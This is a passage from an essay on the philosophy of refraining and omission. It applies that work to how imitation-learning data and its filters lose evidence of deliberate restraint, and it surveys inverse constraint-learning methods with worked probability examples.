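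In the fourth condition, Clarke has in mind a process already under way, such as clearing a table or deliberating about what to do, that would have ended in the action if the intention had not interfered. The second half of the condition excludes cases like the fainting at the start. If forming the intention brought on an attack of narcolepsy, it would prevent her from boxing up the jigsaw, but she would no longer control whether she did.

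These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many ordinary refrainings don't meet them. Often there is no process for the intention to interrupt, as with the woman who has worked around the jigsaw for a fortnight, who isn't on the verge of boxing it up each evening. Awareness at the time isn't always needed either. Someone who decided months ago to skip a conference, and made no travel arrangements, can skip it intentionally without thinking of it on the day.

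A person can also refrain from doing something without intending not to do it. Shepherd recalls Charles, a smoker from Clarke's earlier work who is too unsure of himself to intend not to smoke for a week. Charles can still intend to *try* not to smoke, and if he succeeds, he seems to have refrained. Nelkin and Rickless count this among Clarke's more controversial claims, but they report that he still requires some relevant intention, beyond wanting not to do something and being aware that one isn't doing it.

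Kärki's own requirement comes earlier in the process. She holds that doing the thing must at some point occur to the person, who must evaluate it as something not to do. The person need not put this into words, since an image of the action or a feeling against it is enough. Someone who drives straight home from work, fully in control of the car, doesn't refrain from driving to the shop if the shop never occurs to him.

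Part of Kärki's evidence comes from patients with damage to the frontal lobes. At an appointment with the neurologist who first described their condition, one patient noticed the instruments lying about and took the neurologist's blood pressure, tested his reflexes and looked down his throat. Such patients use whatever objects are around them, and Kärki infers that people can't refrain without the ability to monitor and control their own possible actions. The cases suggest that leaving a tempting object alone requires some such ability, but they are weaker evidence that every refraining by a healthy person begins with a conscious rejection.

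### Foreseen but not intended

Jack promises to water your plants and goes skiing instead. He knows this means he won't water them, but he isn't skiing in order to let them dry out. Shepherd calls it arguable that Jack's omission is intentional, and restricts his own account to omissions that people intend.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, describes Smith, who sees a car accident from the rocking chair on his porch and decides not to help. Zimmerman argues that Smith intentionally omits to help because he could have helped, believed that he could, intended not to, and intentionally did something else, which was to stay in the chair. Smith could intentionally omit to help even if he wanted very much to help, for instance if he was waiting by the telephone to hear from his daughter's kidnappers.

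Smith stays in his chair, so he also doesn't go to get a drink of water. Zimmerman says this omission is unintentional unless Smith intended not to get the drink, even if he had considered getting one. By this test, Jack's failure to water the plants is unintentional. But Clarke describes a walker who comes to a fork and takes the shorter path on the left, realising that he is giving up the scenery on the right. The walker intends only to take the left path, yet Clarke thinks we might correctly say that he intentionally doesn't take the right one. It is hard to find a difference between this case and Smith's that would justify treating them differently. Zimmerman and Clarke seem to disagree about how closely an intention must match what someone leaves undone.

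Paprzycka's normative theory, in *When an Action is an Intentional Omission*, doesn't require an intention. On this theory, someone intentionally omits to do something if she should do it, is able to, doesn't do it, and knows all of this. "Should" covers duties and whatever other people can reasonably expect of her. Jack had promised to water the plants, could have done it and knew that he wasn't going to, so on this theory he intentionally omitted to water them, whatever his aim was.

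One difficulty is that people sometimes try to do what they should and knowingly fail. Paprzycka considers adding a condition that the person did not try, but doesn't think this is right in every case. Someone might start filling in his tax forms and then lie on the couch all day with a novel, knowing that he will miss the deadline. She thinks he intentionally omitted to file, even though he tried in a way. If a cardiac arrest had stopped him instead, he would arguably have been unable to file, so the ability condition would already exclude the case.

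Her theory also offers an explanation of a well-known experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Some participants read about a company chairman who approves a new programme for profit. He knows that it will harm the environment and says that he doesn't care. Eighty-two per cent of these participants agreed that he harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again cares only about profit, but 77 per cent of this group denied that he helped the environment intentionally.

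Paprzycka attributes the difference to the chairman's duty not to harm the environment. He could have fulfilled it, he didn't, and he knew this, so he intentionally omitted *not to harm* the environment. People cancel the awkward double negative and say that he harmed it intentionally. When he helps, he fails in no duty, so people look for an intention to help and find none. The account fits how people explain their answers. Those who say he harmed the environment intentionally tend to mention what he knew, while those who deny he helped it intentionally tend to mention what he didn't intend or want.

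A similar pattern appears when someone hopes to throw a six and does. In an ordinary game of dice, 90 per cent of people say she didn't throw it intentionally. If she knows that a six will set off a bomb and kill somebody, 55 per cent say she threw the six intentionally, although she has no more control over the dice than in the ordinary game.

Paprzycka presents all this as a promising idea, not a finished argument. *Explanations of the Knobe Effect in the Context of a Conflict* describes a further study of people's judgments about agents who face conflicting norms. Neither her account nor Knobe's could explain the results as it stood, though a modified version of hers might.

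These experiments are about how people use the word "intentionally". People may use it partly to assign blame, so it may be an unreliable guide to what Jack cares about. The dry plants are some evidence that he cared more about skiing than about keeping his promise, but no evidence that he likes dry plants.

The normative theory also fits the jigsaw case poorly. Nobody thought the woman should put the jigsaw away, so on Paprzycka's definition she doesn't intentionally omit to put it away, even though she leaves it there deliberately and for a reason. If her sister had asked for a clear table by seven, the definition would apply, and she would intentionally omit to clear the table. But clearing the table is only what she gives up to leave her son his puzzle. Her reason for leaving it shows what she values, whereas other people's expectations help to settle what she can be blamed for.

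### Three descriptions of one evening

Shepherd thinks that a refraining, like an action, is intentional partly because it matches the content of an intention. For example, Jim intends to annoy his spouse by not picking up milk. Unknown to him, she has already bought some and was hoping he wouldn't, so she is pleased. Jim intentionally didn't buy milk, but he didn't intentionally please his spouse, because pleasing her wasn't part of what he intended.

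Likewise, in another of Shepherd's cases, a bystander at the pond believes that a drowning child is only playing. She may intentionally not join in the game, but she doesn't intentionally leave a drowning child unsaved.

The description also determines how long a refraining lasts. Kärki compares turning down one alcoholic drink with turning down alcohol altogether. The first refraining ends once somebody pours that drink into the sink, while the second continues. Someone refraining in either way may behave exactly the same when offered the glass.

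The woman might be refraining under at least three descriptions. She might be avoiding jigsaws, perhaps because she once lost a piece and vowed not to touch them. She might be leaving anyone's unfinished work alone. Or she might be leaving her son's things for him to decide about. All three are true of what she did, and each leads her to leave the jigsaw untouched that evening. The table below shows what she would do in three new cases if she acted only on the description at the left.

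| What she is doing | Her son has finished the jigsaw | A guest has left a half-written letter on the table | Her son asks her to box up the unfinished jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not touching jigsaws | Leaves it | May tidy it away | Leaves it |
| Leaving unfinished work alone | May box it up | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Leaving her son's things for him to decide about | Leaves it until he decides | May tidy it away | Boxes it up |

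No two rows are the same, but not every new case separates every pair. The finished jigsaw and the letter both distinguish a concern for unfinished work from avoiding jigsaws and from respecting her son's wishes, but only his request distinguishes those two from each other.

She may act on more than one of these descriptions, and Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions would probably uncover several. Asked why she isn't touching the jigsaw, the woman might say that it's unfinished, and asked why that matters, she might say that her son wants to finish it himself. She is then intentionally leaving this piece of unfinished work alone, but she may have no general policy about unfinished work. Her last answer is better evidence of what she would do with the finished puzzle. She may also have reasons that the table leaves out. She would probably leave the guest's letter where it was because it is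 private, even if she left the jigsaw alone only to respect her son's wishes.

### Not interfering

We could naturally say that the woman is deliberately not interfering. No particular movement counts as interfering, so this describes more than what her hands are or aren't doing. To interfere is roughly to meddle in something that is for someone else to settle, so whether she interferes by moving the jigsaw depends on whose it is and what he wants. If she sweeps the pieces into the box while her son is at school, she interferes, but the same movements would not be interfering if he had asked her to put the jigsaw away.

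She could also interfere without touching the jigsaw, by telling her son where the piece of sky goes or hiding the box lid so that he can't look at the picture. And she might move the jigsaw for his sake while still leaving it for him to finish. If someone knocks over a glass of water, for example, she may slide the whole puzzle onto a tray and carry it to the sideboard without disturbing a piece.

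When we say that a mother is "deliberately not interfering" with her son's jigsaw puzzle, the word "deliberately" adds that she leaves it alone because what happens to it is up to him. A mother who avoids all jigsaws may also leave the puzzle alone, but she isn't deliberately not interfering, because her reason has nothing to do with his wishes. The phrase therefore gives a reason rather than a movement, though not the whole reason. The first mother might hold off because she respects her son's wishes, because she wants him to learn patience, or because he sulked the last time she helped.

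## Why do refrainings leave so little trace in demonstrations?

The woman could tell us in one sentence why she left the jigsaw on the table, but the recording contains nothing like that sentence. This is partly because the format of a demonstration has no place to record her reason. Engineers also delete some of what people do, or don't do, before training starts. For refrainings like hers, the format matters much more than the deletions, even though what engineers delete is mostly people doing nothing.

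### One entry for each moment

A demonstration records, for each moment, only the action the person took. Suppose there are twenty things the woman could do next as she stands by the sofa, such as pick up a cup, straighten a cushion, clap her hands or sweep the jigsaw into its box. She picks up the cup. She had thought about moving the jigsaw and decided against it, while clapping never crossed her mind, but the recording has an entry for the cup and nothing about the other two.

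Behavioural cloning can't recover the difference, because it lowers the probabilities of the other nineteen actions only by raising the probability of picking up the cup. If the system initially assigns all twenty actions equal probability, each starts at 0.05. Suppose training raises the probability of picking up the cup to 0.905. The other actions then share the remaining 0.095, which is 0.005 each if they fall evenly. Boxing up the jigsaw and clapping both become a tenth as likely as they were before.

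The untaken actions may start with different probabilities. A typical system computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, and each round of training lowers an untaken action's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that, because of recordings from other households where people boxed up puzzles, the system starts with a probability of 0.24 for boxing up the jigsaw and 0.04 for each of the other actions. The first round then lowers the jigsaw's score six times as much as the score for clapping. This larger drop doesn't show that the system has responded to her decision, since it would occur even if she had never noticed the jigsaw. Its size depends on the probability the system gave the action, and what she considered doing has no effect on it. The absence of a probable action may still be evidence of what she values, but using it that way takes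 a further inference, which cloning does not make.

Cloning also provides little guidance for situations that nobody recorded. Suppose that next week somebody leaves a cup on the half-finished puzzle. The woman would lift it straight up and check that no piece had stuck to the bottom. If the recording contains no such moment, the training error doesn't depend on what the system would do there. The system will probably do whatever it does with cups elsewhere. That may include dragging the cup before picking it up, which is harmless on an empty table but would disturb the puzzle.

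A more detailed format doesn't solve the problem. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a system to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. They hired people to play and recorded them twenty times a second. Besides the mouse, the system had twenty keys and buttons, each either on or off at every moment. A record in this form is full of not-doings. For example, the key that drops a held item is off at nearly every moment of every game.

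But the record can't show why a key or button is off. The trained system sometimes came across villages and took rare items from the chests there. A human player might walk past one of these chests because she thinks its contents belong to the villagers. In her record, the button for opening chests would be off, just as it is when she crosses an empty field.

Most of the training material didn't come with recorded keypresses. Baker and colleagues collected about 70,000 hours of suitable video from the internet and trained a second system to work out the keypresses from the pictures. It got 90.6 per cent of them right on recordings set aside for testing. This is possible because pressing a key usually changes the picture. A player's decision to leave a chest shut changes nothing on the screen, so even a perfect version of this system could not detect it.

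Refrainings can go unrecorded even when demonstrations are labelled with words rather than keypresses. In *Physical Words*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained robots to predict verbs for their next actions before moving. For the training data, GPT, a language model, divided recordings into stages and labelled each with one of sixteen action words, such as "approach", "pick", "place" and "push". The list has no word for waiting or for leaving something alone. The researchers checked 500 of the labels by hand and found that 95 per cent were right. Among the mistakes, GPT had sometimes used "click" for people tapping their fingers on a table during a pause, as if they were pressing a button.

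Liu and colleagues could add "leave alone" to the list, but it would be harder to apply than "pick". The woman picks up one or two cups at a time while leaving alone almost everything else in the room. To use the label well, GPT would have to identify which of those things she was leaving alone on purpose.

### What engineers delete

A null action records a moment when the person gave no command. Among Baker and colleagues' human players, who gave commands by keyboard and mouse, it was the most common action, making up 35 per cent of the total. The players might have been waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between two actions or fetching a glass of water. Systems trained to imitate their play did nothing far more often, in many cases more than 95 per cent of the time.

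One likely reason is that a pause makes a further pause easy to predict. While a player is away from the keyboard, the picture may hardly change, and the best guess is that the next action will also be null. The player eventually comes back with a glass of water, but nothing on the screen shows why the pause ended then. A cloned system may therefore keep pausing once it starts.

Baker and colleagues dealt with this by deleting null actions before training. They compared deleting none, deleting all of them, deleting only runs of three or more, and deleting only runs of twenty-one or more. At twenty moments a second, a run of three lasts 0.15 seconds and a run of twenty-one lasts just over a second. They judged the results mainly by how often the trained system made various items. Filtering generally helped, and deleting runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other settings.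 By the time they learned this, they had already trained their largest models and lacked the resources to repeat every experiment.

Scheller, Schraner and Vogel had already cleaned Minecraft recordings in a similar way for a competition to train a system that could find a diamond (*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, 2020). Some of the human recordings ran to 60,000 frames, too long for efficient training. They kept one copy of each repeated action and noted how many frames they had skipped, but where a player did nothing, they cut the frames and did not note how long the pause had lasted.

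They also cut moments containing actions they thought the task didn't need, such as sneaking, which in Minecraft means moving carefully. This may not have mattered for finding diamonds, but people often show restraint in how they do something. The woman would do so if she wiped the table carefully up to the edge of the puzzle. A filter like this can remove careful actions as well as pauses.

In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) tried to keep the pauses that serve a purpose. They worked with Crafter, a simpler, two-dimensional survival game, and used trained programs rather than people as demonstrators. About half of the programs' actions were null, and nearly half of those came while the character was asleep. But some of the waiting was useful, as when a character stood still beside a stone that shielded it from a skeleton's arrows. They therefore deleted everything that happened during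 sleep and any other run of fewer than twenty null actions, and kept the longer waits. This reduced null actions to about 3 per cent of the total.

They then trained one system on the filtered recordings and another on the unfiltered ones. The game has 22 achievements, such as making tools and defeating monsters. A score that combines the success rates for all of them rose from 95.48 to 97.68 out of 100 with filtering. A second measure, which also accounts for health lost and regained, rose from 0.938 to 0.955, where 1 is the maximum. These gains are modest, and without a third system trained with every null action deleted, we can't tell how much it helped to keep the long waits.

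Researchers use similar rules for physical robots. In *SCAP*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used 300 demonstrations to teach a robot arm to select and assemble parts of model houses. They counted a moment as idle if each of the arm's seven joints turned less than 0.0001 radians (about 0.006 degrees) and the gripper's opening changed by less than 0.1 millimetres. They deleted idle moments from the beginning, middle and end of each demonstration, however short the pause.

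The system then learns to go from each remaining position to the next. If a person held a roof still above a house for two seconds before lowering it, the edited demonstration shows them lowering it at once. Lin and colleagues kept the original timestamps, so someone could still tell that there was a pause, but the movements the system learns to copy no longer include it. They also checked that the cuts hadn't introduced sudden jumps, but noted that these checks don't justify leaving out necessary waits when the robot is at work.

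Liu and colleagues also screen their recordings of robots and human hands for frozen motion and for too high a proportion of stationary steps. They base the limits partly on what is normal for each type of recording.

The table below shows what some of these rules would do to pauses of three lengths. A "moment" is one entry in the recording.

| Rule | Pause of 2 moments | Pause of 10 moments | Pause of 100 moments |
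|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, runs of 3 or more | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| Baker and colleagues, runs of 21 or more | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Park and colleagues | Deleted | Deleted | Kept, unless asleep |
| Scheller and colleagues | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Lin and colleagues | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

Two of the rules delete long pauses and keep short ones, while Park and colleagues' rule does the opposite. Both approaches make some sense given the demonstrators. A person who does nothing for a long time may have left the keyboard, but a program doesn't take breaks, so its long waits are more likely to be part of how it plays.

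In the living room, the length of a pause would be a poor guide to whether the woman was showing restraint. She might stand still for a minute because her phone rang, or for just as long because her son was looking for a piece and she didn't want to find it for him.

### What a task score measures

Engineers have good reasons to filter out pauses. A system that does nothing 95 per cent of the time is useless for making tools. In the living room, it would probably leave the jigsaw alone, but it would also leave the cups. Most pauses have nothing to do with what anyone values, and recordings without them are shorter and take less compute to train on, so it is sensible to train a tidying robot mostly on tidying.

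Engineers judge their filters by how well the trained system performs its task. Baker and colleagues measured how many items their system made, and Park and colleagues measured achievements and health. If a filter deletes something the system needed for these, the score may fall. For example, a system that hasn't learned to shelter behind the stone may lose health to arrows, which would lower one of Park and colleagues' two measures.

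Suppose instead that some step in the cleaning removed every sign of the scruple that keeps the player from opening the villagers' chests. A system trained on the cleaned recordings might open more chests, collect more materials and make more items. An engineer comparing the scores would see no loss, and possibly an improvement.

To find out what is lost by filtering, researchers would have to train one system on the full recordings and another on the filtered ones, then count how many things each one disturbs that the demonstrators had deliberately left alone. The recordings don't show which things those were, so the researchers would first have to ask the demonstrators or choose situations in which the answer was clear beforehand.

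### Refraining with busy hands

If somebody ran this experiment, they might find that filtering makes little difference in the jigsaw example, because the woman doesn't have to stand still to leave the jigsaw alone. She is busy with the cups and cushions for most of the evening.

Suppose the robot records her for ten minutes at twenty moments a second, and 35 per cent of her actions are null, as with the Minecraft players. She is then idle for 4,200 of the 12,000 moments, but she is refraining from moving the jigsaw during all 12,000. If an engineer deletes the null actions, the recording still shows her carrying cups past the jigsaw, with nothing to mark that she is leaving it alone deliberately. If the engineer puts them back, the system gets 4,200 more moments in which she doesn't touch the jigsaw, including some when she was wondering where a cushion belonged, and nothing in those marks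 her refraining either.

Refraining depends on what a person intends, unlike idleness, which depends on what her body is doing. The Minecraft player who goes to get a glass of water is idle but needn't be refraining from anything. The woman who picks up the laundry basket to stop herself from adding a piece to the puzzle is refraining, though she isn't idle.

Sometimes a person refrains by keeping still. Clarke's person at the chocolate box would produce a series of null actions, and his mime would produce nearly the same while holding her pose. A filter as strict as Lin and colleagues' might delete most of her performance from the data.

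Filtering can therefore destroy some evidence of refraining. Suppose the woman reaches for the piece of sky, stops with her hand above it for a second, and draws back. Filtering keeps the reach and the withdrawal because they involve movement, but it may remove the pause. Her hand then seems to go out and come straight back, which looks less like a change of mind. The minute she spends waiting for her son to find a piece could disappear too. Keeping these pauses would give an observer something to interpret, but a system trained on them by behavioral cloning would learn at most to pause in similar situations.

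Another kind of data cleaning could weaken the evidence of her restraint, which extends over many evenings. Liu and colleagues compare recordings of the same task in the same scene. They treat recordings as near-duplicates if the person's or robot's wrist positions differ by no more than two centimetres at corresponding key moments, and they keep at most two of them. This is reasonable for teaching a robot to handle objects in different positions, since the tenth nearly identical movement adds little. Few people repeat their movements closely enough when tidying a room for the rule to apply to them. But if it did apply to the woman's fortnight of tidying, it would reduce fourteen evenings of working around the jigsaw to two, which would be much weaker evidence of a settled habit.

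Engineers can also exclude such evidence before recording starts, through the tasks they choose. If they collect only coding tasks in which the code needed changing, they will have no examples of a programmer rightly leaving it as it was.

In the jigsaw example, the most useful evidence is probably in the busy moments, which all of these idle-time filters would largely keep. Those moments show that the woman was trying to tidy the room, that the jigsaw was within reach, and that she left it there while she put other things away. How much we can learn from this about her values depends on how much moving the jigsaw would have helped her tidy the room.

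## What can be inferred from an option that was not taken?

Suppose the woman has guests coming and needs the living-room table for the food. Boxing up the jigsaw would take two minutes, but she leaves it where it is and fetches a folding table from the garage. Anyone who knows what she is trying to do can see that she passed up an easier option, and can guess that something ruled it out. If she leaves the jigsaw alone on an evening when nobody needs the table, we learn much less, because she might well have left it there even if she had no reason to avoid moving it.

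Robotics researchers have built a family of methods on this idea. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an expert takes the upper one although the lower one is quicker. A lion is sitting on the lower bridge, but the simulator in which engineers train their robot has no lion. A robot that knows only that it should reach the goal quickly will take the lower bridge and get eaten. If it also considers that the expert chose the slower route, it can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, without knowing why.

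The robot infers a constraint, which is a set of situations or actions that the demonstrator rules out, however much they would help with the task. The strength of the inference depends on the forgone gain, which is how much better the avoided option would have served the known task than the option the demonstrator took. The forgone gain is large when the woman fetches the folding table. On an ordinary evening it may be negative, because boxing up a jigsaw takes work.

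### From rewards to a Bayes factor

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. They start from a task with a known reward function, which gives every possible course of action (a trajectory, written ξ) a total reward R(ξ). They don't expect people to choose the best trajectory every time. In their model, which they took from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, better trajectories are just more probable:

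P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory available to the person, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

A constraint removes all the trajectories that break it. The others keep their rewards, but the sum we divide by is now smaller, so each of them becomes more probable. Let p be the probability that the person would have broken the constraint if it had not existed. The removed trajectories then made up a share p of the original sum, so the new sum is

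Z(C) = (1 − p) Z.

A trajectory that respects the constraint had probability exp(R)/Z before and has probability exp(R)/((1 − p)Z) now. If we divide the second expression by the first, the rewards cancel and 1/(1 − p) is left. With N independent demonstrations that all respect the constraint, we multiply N such terms together:

Bayes factor = 1/(1 − p)^N.

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the two hypotheses are that the constraint exists and that it doesn't. Scobee and Sastry instead state their rule as a search for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable, which is the one with the largest p among those that no demonstration breaks.

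If the woman would otherwise box up the jigsaw on half of evenings, the factor doubles each evening she leaves it. It passes 100 on the seventh evening, when it reaches 128. If she would otherwise box it up on one evening in a hundred, the factor takes 459 evenings, or about fifteen months, to reach 100.

The evidence multiplies the odds of the constraint by 100, so the final odds also depend on how plausible the constraint was to begin with. Scobee and Sastry treat all the constraints they consider as equally probable at the start. Someone who thought the odds were a thousand to one against the woman having any rule about this jigsaw would still think them ten to one against after seeing the evidence.

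### Temptation

The role of the forgone gain is easiest to see when there are only two options. Say the woman can leave the jigsaw or box it up, and boxing it up would earn d more points. If leaving it has a weight of 1 in the sum, boxing it up has a weight of exp(d). The probability that she would box it up if nothing ruled that out is therefore exp(d)/(1 + exp(d)), and one evening of leaving it gives a Bayes factor of

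1 + exp(d).

| Forgone gain d | Chance that she boxes it up if nothing rules it out | Bayes factor from one evening | Evenings needed for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 8.4 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 7 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 95 |

How much we can learn from restraint is roughly proportional to the temptation, because the logarithm of the factor is close to d once d is well above zero. When boxing up the jigsaw would be more trouble for her than it was worth, anybody would leave it alone, so we learn almost nothing from one evening of her doing so.

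"Temptation" here means what she stood to gain in the task, whatever she felt about it. So even settled restraint, which shows few outward signs, can be inferred. Each evening when a clear table would have been useful to her counts as evidence.

The formula can also be used to calculate the loss from deleting near-duplicate recordings. If p is 0.3, fourteen evenings give a factor of about 147, and the two that a strict filter would keep give a factor of about 2. But the larger number is right only if the evenings are independent. If the lid of the jigsaw box was missing for the whole fortnight, that alone could explain all fourteen evenings, and the last thirteen would add little to the first.

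### Which constraint?

Choosing a constraint by its Bayes factor alone gives an absurd result. The constraint with the largest Bayes factor is always the one that forbids everything the demonstrator did not do, because it removes the most trajectories without contradicting the recording. For the woman, it would forbid clapping, sitting down and opening the window.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only constraints that rule out a single state, action or feature of the surroundings. Their program adds the constraint with the largest p, recalculates, adds the next, and stops when another constraint would hardly bring its predictions closer to what the demonstrators did. Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set always removes at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

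They tested the program on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, where the task was to get from one bottom corner to the other by a short route. From 100 simulated demonstrations, it correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden squares, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Since the goal was to the right, demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban, so its absence was not surprising. This case belongs in the bottom row of the table above, because the ban was real and every demonstrator obeyed it, but obeying it barely changed their routes.

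In the other test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed point, with an obstacle on the floor in the way. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide and used the program to infer which squares were off limits. It detected the obstacle but marked only some of the squares it covered, which was enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. A looser stopping rule might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of more such mistakes.

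The reward function in this test came from recordings of people crossing the same space with no obstacle in it. These gave the program a baseline, so it could attribute deviations from that baseline to the obstacle. Something similar might work in the living room. If the robot has seen the woman clear newspapers and plates off the table on nine evenings out of ten, then p is about 0.9 for things left on the table, and a single evening on which she leaves the jigsaw there gives a factor of 10.

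### Cheaper routes

A year before Scobee and Sastry, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) developed the same idea without probabilities in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the demonstrator does the task in the way that minimizes a cost function without breaking any constraint. Any physically possible way that scores lower on that function must then break a constraint that the learner doesn't know about.

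Suppose the jigsaw is on the floor, and the woman walks round it on her way to the kitchen. The direct route would have crossed three squares of floor, A, B and C, so at least one of them must be off limits. On another evening she steps on A to reach the bookshelf and on C to reach the window, so the square that is off limits must be B.

Chou and colleagues' program does this with a great many routes at once. To find routes more efficient than the demonstrated one, it starts from one such route, alters it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it more efficient and physically possible, and repeats. It then looks for a way to label every square 0 (allowed) or 1 (forbidden) so that each square on a demonstrated route gets a 0 and each more efficient route contains at least one 1. Usually many labellings fit, so to find out whether a square is certainly forbidden, the program labels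 it 0 and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, the square must be forbidden.

A more efficient route that differs from the demonstration in twenty places isn't much help, since any of them could be why the demonstrator avoided it. The program therefore also creates routes by changing only small parts of a demonstration. If a more efficient route differs at only one point, that point must be forbidden.

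In a small example, a five-by-five grid contained a U-shaped forbidden area. There are about 34 million ways to choose which of the 25 squares are forbidden. The squares crossed in four demonstrations narrowed these to 256 possibilities, and the more efficient routes that the demonstrators had passed up narrowed them to three.

No further demonstration could have decided between the last three, because they differed over two squares and there was no task for which a better route went through only one of them. Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit. To be certain that a particular point is forbidden, we need a better route on which every other point is known to be allowed. The forbidden point must then be within one step of an allowed one. So we can learn with certainty only the outermost layer of a forbidden area, one step deep, and often not even all of that. When a better route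 means a shorter one, we can learn nothing from a stretch that the demonstrator walked in a straight line, since no shorter route exists.

Recordings of the woman's walks around the jigsaw on the floor could establish that she won't step on the edge pieces. Concluding that she won't step on the middle requires a further assumption, for instance that forbidden areas don't have holes. That assumption is very safe for jigsaws but less safe for people's scruples, since someone may refuse to read a letter that a colleague has left open but happily move it to dust the desk.

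Chou and colleagues also tried the method on people, who steered a car round a box and between trees in a driving simulator. People don't drive perfectly, so a slightly lower-cost route that they missed may have been safe. The program therefore treated a route as certainly forbidden only if it cost less than 90 per cent as much as the driver's. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability that the route was forbidden fell steadily from one to zero. As the researchers had expected, the errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

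In their last experiment, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground without going anywhere the slope was 0.05 or more. From that one demonstration, the program recovered the limit exactly. A limit on slope is more useful than a list of forbidden places because it also applies to new terrain. But the program had to be given a map of the slopes and told to look for a constraint on slope.

### Which description?

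When we choose features, we also choose among the descriptions under which someone might be refraining. If the room contains only one jigsaw, and it is also the only unfinished work and the only thing of her son's there, then constraints against disturbing jigsaws, unfinished work or his things all remove exactly the same trajectories, so they have the same p and the same Bayes factor, however many evenings we record. Scobee and Sastry's rule can show that she is leaving the jigsaw alone for some reason, but it gives no grounds for preferring one of these reasons over the others.

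How she treats other objects can help. If her son's football boots are on the rug and she puts them in the hall, Scobee and Sastry's method rules out a constraint against moving his things. One exception is enough, because their formula gives probability zero to any trajectory that breaks a constraint. They acknowledge that this is too strict for constraints that people generally respect but occasionally break. It is also too strict for the woman, who may generally leave her son's things for him to decide about but move his boots because she knows what he wants done with them.

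*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ban with a penalty, so that breaking a constraint is discouraged but possible. Its example is a driver who keeps to the speed limit except in an emergency. A penalty is probably closer to what most people have in mind when they choose not to do something, but the two can be hard to tell apart.

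Suppose the forgone gain is 2 and the woman puts a penalty of 4 on disturbing the jigsaw. She will leave it alone 88 per cent of the time. If she had an absolute rule, she would always leave it alone. Seeing her leave it alone on one evening therefore favours the rule over the penalty by a factor of only 1.14. If the forgone gain were 6, someone with the penalty would leave the jigsaw alone only 12 per cent of the time, and the factor would be 8.4. To learn how much she cares, we need to see her on evenings when she would gain a lot by disturbing it.

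### From grids to robots

Both early methods depend on dividing the world into a manageable number of squares or options, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of possible constraints with a neural network that estimates whether a given action is allowed in a given situation. Training alternates between two steps. The first trains a simulated robot to earn as much reward as it can without doing what the network currently marks as forbidden. The second adjusts the network to forbid more of what this robot does and less of what the expert did. The training objective also includes a term that favors forbidding as little as possible. This approach, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, has become one of the two main ways of learning constraints.

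In one test, a simulated vehicle earned points for driving onto certain tiles of a track. The expert drove round the track as intended. A vehicle trained only on the points went back and forth over a single tile, which earned more points. A vehicle trained with the constraint network learned to drive round the track. In two further tests, simulated legged robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the expert never moved back past a certain line, and the robots learned not to cross it.

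Anwar and colleagues then applied the constraint learned from a four-legged robot to two other robots, one of which had two legs disabled. Both did about as well as experts. The team compared this with two simpler methods, including one that only trained a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from an unconstrained robot's. Robots using those methods never broke the constraint either, but they got less reward than robots that ignored it, probably because the methods forbade far too much. Counting violations would not have revealed this problem, because a robot commits very few when nearly everything is forbidden.

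The line in these tests was about as simple as a constraint can be. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, found that such methods did relatively poorly on more complicated shapes. In their own method, a robot arm learns to reach a target without passing near or over some cups. The program generates routes with higher reward than the demonstrations, and marks points on those routes as forbidden if they are far enough from anything the demonstrators did. Someone has to choose the minimum distance. Peng and Billard admit that this can be tricky, and that at a distance of zero nearly everything the demonstrators didn't visit becomes forbidden, which is the absurd answer that Scobee and Sastry had to exclude.

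McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the earlier calculation to a world in which actions sometimes go wrong. Their simulated demonstrators slipped in a random direction one time in ten and would accept some risk of ending up in a forbidden square. The program's fifth choice was still a real constraint, but its sixth was a mistake on the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered, and it missed real constraints further out. We would expect mistakes at the edge because demonstrators would occasionally have entered an allowed square next to their usual routes, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it was forbidden. The absence of the distant squares is not such evidence, because nobody would have gone there in any case.

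### What recent work has changed

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, asked what these methods recover even when they work perfectly. Imagine someone driving through a forest without hitting a tree. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, we learn from her driving all the positions and speeds from which hitting a tree is inevitable, and not just where the trees are. A driver who never hits a tree is also never in a position from which she must hit one, so her driving is the same whether we say she is avoiding the trees or avoiding those positions and speeds.

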